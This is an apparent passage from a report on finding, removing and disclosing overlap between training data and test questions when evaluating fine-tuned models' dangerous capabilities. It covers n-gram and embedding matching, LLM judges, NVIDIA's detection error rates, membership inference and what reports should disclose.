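If *r* is 0.5, the standard error is 5.4 points. If a model always gets all three questions right or all three wrong, the standard error is again nearly 7 points, because the extra questions add no information. The same applies to CTFs from one competition or sequences from one family. Running the model more often on the same questions doesn't solve this.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many protocols. With one question per protocol and a score of 36%, reducing it to 2 percentage points takes 576 protocols. OpenAI kept about half of the protocols submitted for TroubleshootingBench, and at that rate, getting 576 would take over 1,100 submissions.

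The hacking results show that a small test gives weak evidence of improvement. Qwen3-32B's Cybench score rose from 5.0% to 17.5% because it solved 7 of the 40 challenges instead of 2. Its improvement across all 323 challenges is much better evidence that the training worked.

Extra questions reduce chance error but not inflation from contamination, so a larger test can be less accurate than a smaller one. Suppose an evaluator can choose between 52 uncontaminated questions and 1,000 questions that inflate the score by 8 points. If the true score is about 36%, the small test will typically be off by 7 points and the large one by 8, almost all of it inflation. If the inflation were only 4 points, the large test would be off by a little over 4 and would be the better choice. The evaluator rarely knows the inflation in advance, but can run both tests on the same model. If the large test gives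 a much higher score and the questions are equally difficult, the large test is probably contaminated.

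## How can remaining overlap be found, removed and reported?

Test items can still get into the training data even when an evaluator divides the material carefully. Public datasets often include parts of other datasets, and a language model that writes training examples may reproduce questions it has memorized. In *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, the researchers searched their training data for the tests they planned to use. They found exact copies of 899 of the 900 items in the main part of PL-Guard, so they stopped using it, although it would otherwise have been their ideal outside test. They dropped only the matching items from another test, 149 out of 1,000.

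An evaluator who searches for overlap before training can remove the overlapping training examples and keep the test whole. Most decontamination pipelines first find possible matches with a search that takes little compute, then examine those matches more closely.

### Matching runs of words

The simplest search is for runs of consecutive words, called n-grams, that occur in both a training example and a test question. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI checked for shared runs of 13 words in GPT-3's training data and 50 characters in GPT-4's.

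Searching for shorter runs of matching words finds more copies but also more coincidental matches, especially in multiple-choice tests. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions that both have the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". A search that includes the options can wrongly flag one question as a copy of the other.

Researchers turn the matches into a score in two common ways. If G(*q*) is the set of runs in a test question and G(*s*) the set in a training sample, then

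**containment = |G(*q*) ∩ G(*s*)| / |G(*q*)|**

**Jaccard similarity = |G(*q*) ∩ G(*s*)| / |G(*q*) ∪ G(*s*)|.**

Containment is the share of the question's runs that also occur in the sample. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared runs by the number of distinct runs in the two texts combined, so it can be too low to flag a question inside a long document. A 30-word question has 23 runs of eight words, and a 3,000-word document has 2,993. If the document contains the whole question and no run repeats, containment is 1 but Jaccard similarity is about 0.008.

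Averages can also hide copies. *CHIMERA* (2026), a paper on artificially generated training questions, takes each training question's highest Jaccard similarity to any test question and reports the average over the training set. For GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, the average was exactly zero, so no training question shared a run of eight words with a test question. A small positive average would be harder to interpret, because ten exact copies among 100,000 otherwise unrelated questions would give an average of only 0.0001.

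Search programs save time by checking only some positions in a text, which can make them miss short questions. A program that checks a run of *n* tokens at every *m*th position is certain to find a copied passage only if it has at least *n* + *m* − 1 tokens. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic language model, used runs of eight tokens and checked every third position, so the search could find any copy of at least ten tokens. With the tool's default of every tenth position, the minimum would have been 17 tokens, and the search could have missed 7.61% of the test entries.

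### Comparing meaning

A search for word runs also misses paraphrases. Suppose the training data contain this version of the chromatography question about the felt-tip pen:

> Before separating some dyes on filter paper, Maria marked the baseline in washable marker, not pencil. What problem will she run into?

This has no run of three words in common with the original, so it would pass any of the searches above. To catch it, an evaluator can use an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors *u* and *v*, the usual measure is

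**cosine similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),**

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Choosing a similarity threshold is difficult. Maria's paraphrase might score 0.84 against the test question, while a legitimate question about why the water must stay below the starting line scores 0.81. A threshold of 0.85 would miss the paraphrase, and one of 0.80 would flag both questions. Translations are harder to detect, because only embedding models trained on several languages can recognize them.

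Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to shortlist the most similar training examples for each test question. They then had a stronger language model, such as GPT-4, judge whether each pair was really the same question. A good judge should flag Maria's question but not the one about the water level. They found that CodeAlpaca, a training set that GPT-3.5 had generated, contained reworded versions of 12.8% of the HumanEval programming problems. Evaluators who use a model to write specialist training data, as OpenAI did with o3, also risk including reworded test questions.

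### NVIDIA's pipeline and its error rates

NVIDIA combined all these methods to check the fine-tuning data for two open-weight models, and measured how often they fail. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the pipeline has four stages:

1. The program reduces each training sample to its problem statement and strips out standard text that recurs across the dataset.
2. It compares the sample with every test question by word runs and by embeddings. For each question, it shortlists the 20 samples with the highest combined score and the top two on each measure.
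3. Pairs above a minimum similarity go to a judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which labels the relationship and rates from 0 to 4 how important it is to remove the sample.
4. The program removes a sample if the judge labels it as contamination and rates it 3 or 4.

Nobody knows how much contamination real training data contain, so NVIDIA created contaminated examples to test the pipeline. It altered questions from GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, in 13 ways and at four strengths, which produced 14,063 questions that the pipeline should catch. It also used 12,763 questions from other tests in the same fields as examples that the pipeline should leave alone.

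Word runs alone caught about a quarter of the altered questions. Embeddings caught 61.2% for Terminal-Bench and 47.4% for GPQA, at a threshold strict enough to avoid false alarms. The judge caught 87.5% and 79.1%, and wrongly flagged only one of the 12,763 other questions. Detection depended heavily on the kind of alteration, even when NVIDIA counted a question as caught if any of the three methods found it:

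| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact copy | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Only the end of the question kept | 80.9% | 71.1% |
| More general version of the problem | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

The overall figures depend on which alterations NVIDIA chose, so they don't show what share of real contamination the pipeline finds. They may be too low, because NVIDIA altered some questions too heavily for them to help a model answer the originals. They may also be too high, because real contamination takes forms that NVIDIA didn't try. For instance, the pipeline searches only problem statements, so it misses leaks that appear only in the answers.

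NVIDIA searched the fine-tuning data for questions from 30 tests, including one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, and removed 20,671 samples. These made up only about 0.09% of the data, but they matched 1,808 test questions, or 6.0% of the total, and a quarter of the problems in MATH-500. Some of the samples that matched MATH-500 were in Chinese, and others asked for a number derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator.

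The share of training data that overlaps with a test is therefore a poor guide to how much of the test has leaked. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another family of open models, describes contamination as rare because it affected at most 0.026% of the documents in any source. The developers still removed 88,625 documents. They had searched for matches to 208 tests but removed only those for the 18 tests on which they report results. An evaluator who later uses one of the other 190 can't assume its questions are absent from the training data.

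NVIDIA's definition of contamination may also be too broad for estimating what an attacker could achieve. It includes "method leakage", in which a training problem has the same solution method as a test question but different details. Suppose a test question states how far a dye and water traveled up a strip of paper and asks for the ratio of the two distances. A training problem with other distances could count as contamination, even though it teaches a skill that works on any strip. An attacker could train on such problems, so removing them could make the estimate too low.

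When the subject is dangerous, a commercial model used as the judge may also refuse to read the material, and sending it questions from a withheld test reveals them to another company. An evaluator could avoid both problems by running, on its own machines, an open-weight judge that doesn't refuse, but would have to measure that judge's error rates too.

### What a clean audit leaves open

Many audits only search for runs of words that appear in both the training data and the test. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check the plans of AI agents for unsafe actions. They found no ten-word runs shared by its training data and the two tests they used, and concluded that the results reflect generalization rather than memorization.

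The audit is good evidence against exact copies, but it can't support that conclusion. The researchers took many of their training tasks from four other safety benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 rewrite them. If any of those tasks closely resembled a task in the tests, the rewriting could have removed the shared wording and kept the substance. An embedding search followed by a judge could have looked for such matches.

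*Rufus-Air* (2026) found 26 contaminated pairs of training and test items by matching runs of words. It then confirmed 42 more by manually reviewing the closest matches from an embedding search. Matching runs of words had found only 38% of the 68 known pairs, although most of the contaminated samples were exact copies or had only minor changes in format.

Checks can miss overlap even when a language model judges the most similar pairs. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items and found no shared runs of 13 words. A language model then judged the 190 most similar pairs and found no contamination. But the researchers chose those pairs by shared vocabulary, so the model might never have seen a thoroughly reworded test item. They also compared only the task instructions, though the model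 they trained learned from 2,852 recorded attempts at those tasks. For hacking tests, a recorded attempt could contain a technique from a published solution even if the instructions look new.

### How much overlap is acceptable?

According to Chanda and colleagues, the developers of Tulu 3, a set of open models, excluded any training dataset that overlapped with more than 2% of their evaluation suite. The official release also leaves out individual matching samples. In their own audit, described earlier, Chanda and colleagues found an overlap of 20.77% for one set of hard math problems, about ten times the Tulu limit.

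The two figures aren't directly comparable. The 20.77% counts unconfirmed matches with anything in a pool of 309 training tasks. The Tulu limit applies to one dataset at a time, so ten datasets that each overlapped with a different 2% of the tests would all be acceptable, even though together they covered 20%.

If 2% of a test's items leak, they can add at most 2 points to the score directly, though they may also help the model with other items. Two points hardly matter for a model that scores 20 points below a danger threshold, but they could decide the result for a model one point above it. An evaluator should therefore set the limit on overlap for all the training data together, and make it stricter when the score is close to the threshold.

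### What removal costs

Stricter detection finds more overlap but also discards more legitimate material. Suppose an evaluator has 100,000 training samples, of which 1,000 overlap with the test. A detector catches 87.5% of the overlapping samples and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,000.

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overlapping samples | 875 | 125 |
| Legitimate samples | 990 | 98,010 |

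More than half of the samples the evaluator removes are legitimate. The 125 overlapping samples that remain could still greatly distort the test results. If the test has 500 questions and each of them matches a different question, a quarter of the test is still in the training data.

Losing these 990 of 99,000 legitimate samples can damage the training set more than losing a random 1% would. The detector flags samples because they resemble the test, and the legitimate samples that most resemble it cover the same procedures and problems. If 5,000 samples cover the tested procedures and all 990 losses fall among them, the evaluator has discarded about a fifth of the most relevant material, which an attacker would keep.

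At the false-alarm rate that NVIDIA measured on questions from other tests in the same fields, the evaluator would lose only about eight legitimate samples. The loss could be higher for a specialist dataset, which probably contains many more similar but distinct texts, such as two laboratories' instructions for the same procedure.

False alarms can be far more common than 1%. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that decontamination removed 17.41% of one multilingual dataset (60,367 of 346,751 examples), and that most of the removed examples were false positives. The *Rufus-Air* developers removed 658 samples to be safe, though they had confirmed contamination in only 58. Losing the other 600 made little difference to a training set of nine million examples, but 600 samples could be a large part of a small biology dataset.

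Reviewing matches before removing them reduces the loss of training data. The *Jais 3* developers found that many of their matches were Quranic verses, sayings of the Prophet Muhammad or standard instructions, which appear in many documents as well as in the tests. One passage matched 11,485 documents. They exempted these passages before removing anything. A biology evaluator could do the same for standard safety warnings and common protocol steps. If a long document contains a test question, the evaluator can cut only the question.

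The evaluator can train the model once with the samples that remain doubtful and once without them, as in the bracketing runs described earlier, and see whether the result changes.

### Checks on a trained model

An evaluator who can't search a model's pretraining data has to look for signs of contamination in the model's behavior. Membership inference methods estimate whether a model was trained on a particular text, often from the probability the model assigns to it. If a model predicts a test question much better than similar questions written later, the test question may have been in its training data.

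But a model may also assign a high probability to a text because the text is simple or full of stock phrases. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues found that these methods were barely better than random guessing in most settings. One reason is that a model usually trains on each pretraining text only a few times. A small fine-tuning set that the model trains on repeatedly should leave stronger traces.

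Later training can hide those traces. Wang and colleagues could detect leaked questions in reasoning models after supervised fine-tuning, but a short period of reinforcement learning hid most of the signs. This is a particular problem for evaluations like OpenAI's gpt-oss study, which relied on reinforcement learning.

Another check is to give the model the beginning of a test question and see whether it can complete the rest, as Wu and colleagues did with MATH-500. Yang and colleagues point out that this can produce false positives, because a model may complete a predictable question it has never seen, and false negatives, because a model trained on paraphrases won't reproduce the original wording.

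These methods are more useful for deciding where to look than for proving that a test is uncontaminated. CoDeC probes a trained model for traces of a test, and NVIDIA, for example, used it to help choose which tests to include in its search.

### Rewritten and new tests

An evaluator can also reword the test and see whether the score falls, as it should if the model has memorized particular wording. This check misses models trained on paraphrases of the test, and it can give false alarms because rewording can lower a model's score even when the model hasn't memorized anything.

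Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured this sensitivity in 13 models on four tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. They had a language model write several paraphrases of each question and removed any that changed the meaning. They then compared each model's result on the original wording, right or wrong, with its most common result across all versions. For some models, the two differed on up to 23% of questions. The overall score usually moved by less than 5 points, because many of the changes canceled out.

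Memorizing the original wording could explain why a model gets the original question right and a paraphrase wrong. But the reverse also happened often, and memorization can't explain that. An evaluator should therefore count changes in both directions, because a few questions that a model answers correctly only in their original form are weak evidence of contamination.

A fall in the overall score is stronger evidence but can still mislead. On GSM8K, all 13 models scored between 3.3 and 6.4 points lower on average when the researchers included the paraphrases. Some of the models may have memorized parts of this widely used test, but flawed paraphrases could also explain much of the fall. When people checked a sample from the four tests, they judged that between 2% and 8% of the paraphrases weren't exactly equivalent to the originals.

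An evaluator can separate memorization from sensitivity to wording by rewording both the old test and a set of new questions that the model can't have seen. Suppose rewording lowers the model's score by 9 points on the old test and by 5 on the new questions. Only the 4-point difference suggests memorization, and only if the two sets are otherwise similar.

A newly written test avoids the problem of wording, but a model could score lower on it because the new questions are harder. The evaluator can check this with an older model that scores well above chance and whose training data end before either test existed. If the older model scores the same on both tests and the newer model does much better on the old test, contamination is the more likely explanation.

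### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge these checks only if the developer describes them. In *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (2024), Zhang, Klyman and colleagues examined 30 developers and found that only nine either published overlap statistics or released training data that others could search. They proposed that developers do one or the other whenever they report results on public tests.

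Even when the information is public, it can be hard to find. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), which traces how recent models depend on other models and datasets, found details of Olmo 3's decontamination scattered across model pages, dataset pages and figure captions. By contrast, the developers of MegaMath, a collection of mathematical text, published a separate record of what they removed for each test.

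Official guidance covers the subject in general terms. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, calls for developers of the most advanced models to run valid, reproducible evaluations and to draw out a model's capabilities as well as the attackers they are worried about could. A developer that follows the code therefore has to deal with both scores that are too high and scores that are too low. In the United States, the *Generative AI Profile* (2024) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends verifying where training and test data came from and warns against drawing conclusions about capability from narrow or anecdotal tests.

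For a model that the evaluator fine-tuned on dangerous subjects, a useful report would include:

| Information | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|
| Type, source and amount of training material, and the number of passes through it | How closely the training resembles an attacker's |
| Who wrote the training material and the tests | Whether they may share facts or habits |
| What the evaluator kept out of training: questions, source documents or whole competitions | What kind of new problem the score represents |
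| The tests searched for, and whether the search covered answers and solutions | Which leaks the search could have missed |
| The search method, thresholds and measured error rates | How much overlap probably remains |
| The number of samples flagged, reviewed and removed, and the share of each test they matched | Whether removal was too weak or too broad |
| Every use of a test to choose settings or versions | Whether the evaluator tuned the model to the test |
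| Scores with and without the matching items | How much the result depends on them |

The last item can make a large difference. When *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* removed the leaked questions from its logic test, individual models' results changed by 0.7 to 22.2 points. *IronLLM* (2026) found differences within 2.5 points for most tests and concluded that contamination had little effect. As explained earlier, though, this comparison can miss part of the effect.

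A developer can report overlap without publishing hazardous material. The public report can describe the material by type and quantity, and outside reviewers can inspect the matching pairs under a confidentiality agreement.

When a test is withheld, the developer shouldn't see the questions and may not want to hand over its training data. The test's holder can instead convert each run of words into a hash, a code that is impractical to turn back into a long run of text. The developer then converts its training data in the same way and looks for matching codes. This finds only exact copies. To find paraphrases, someone has to see both sets of text, such as a reviewer both sides trust.
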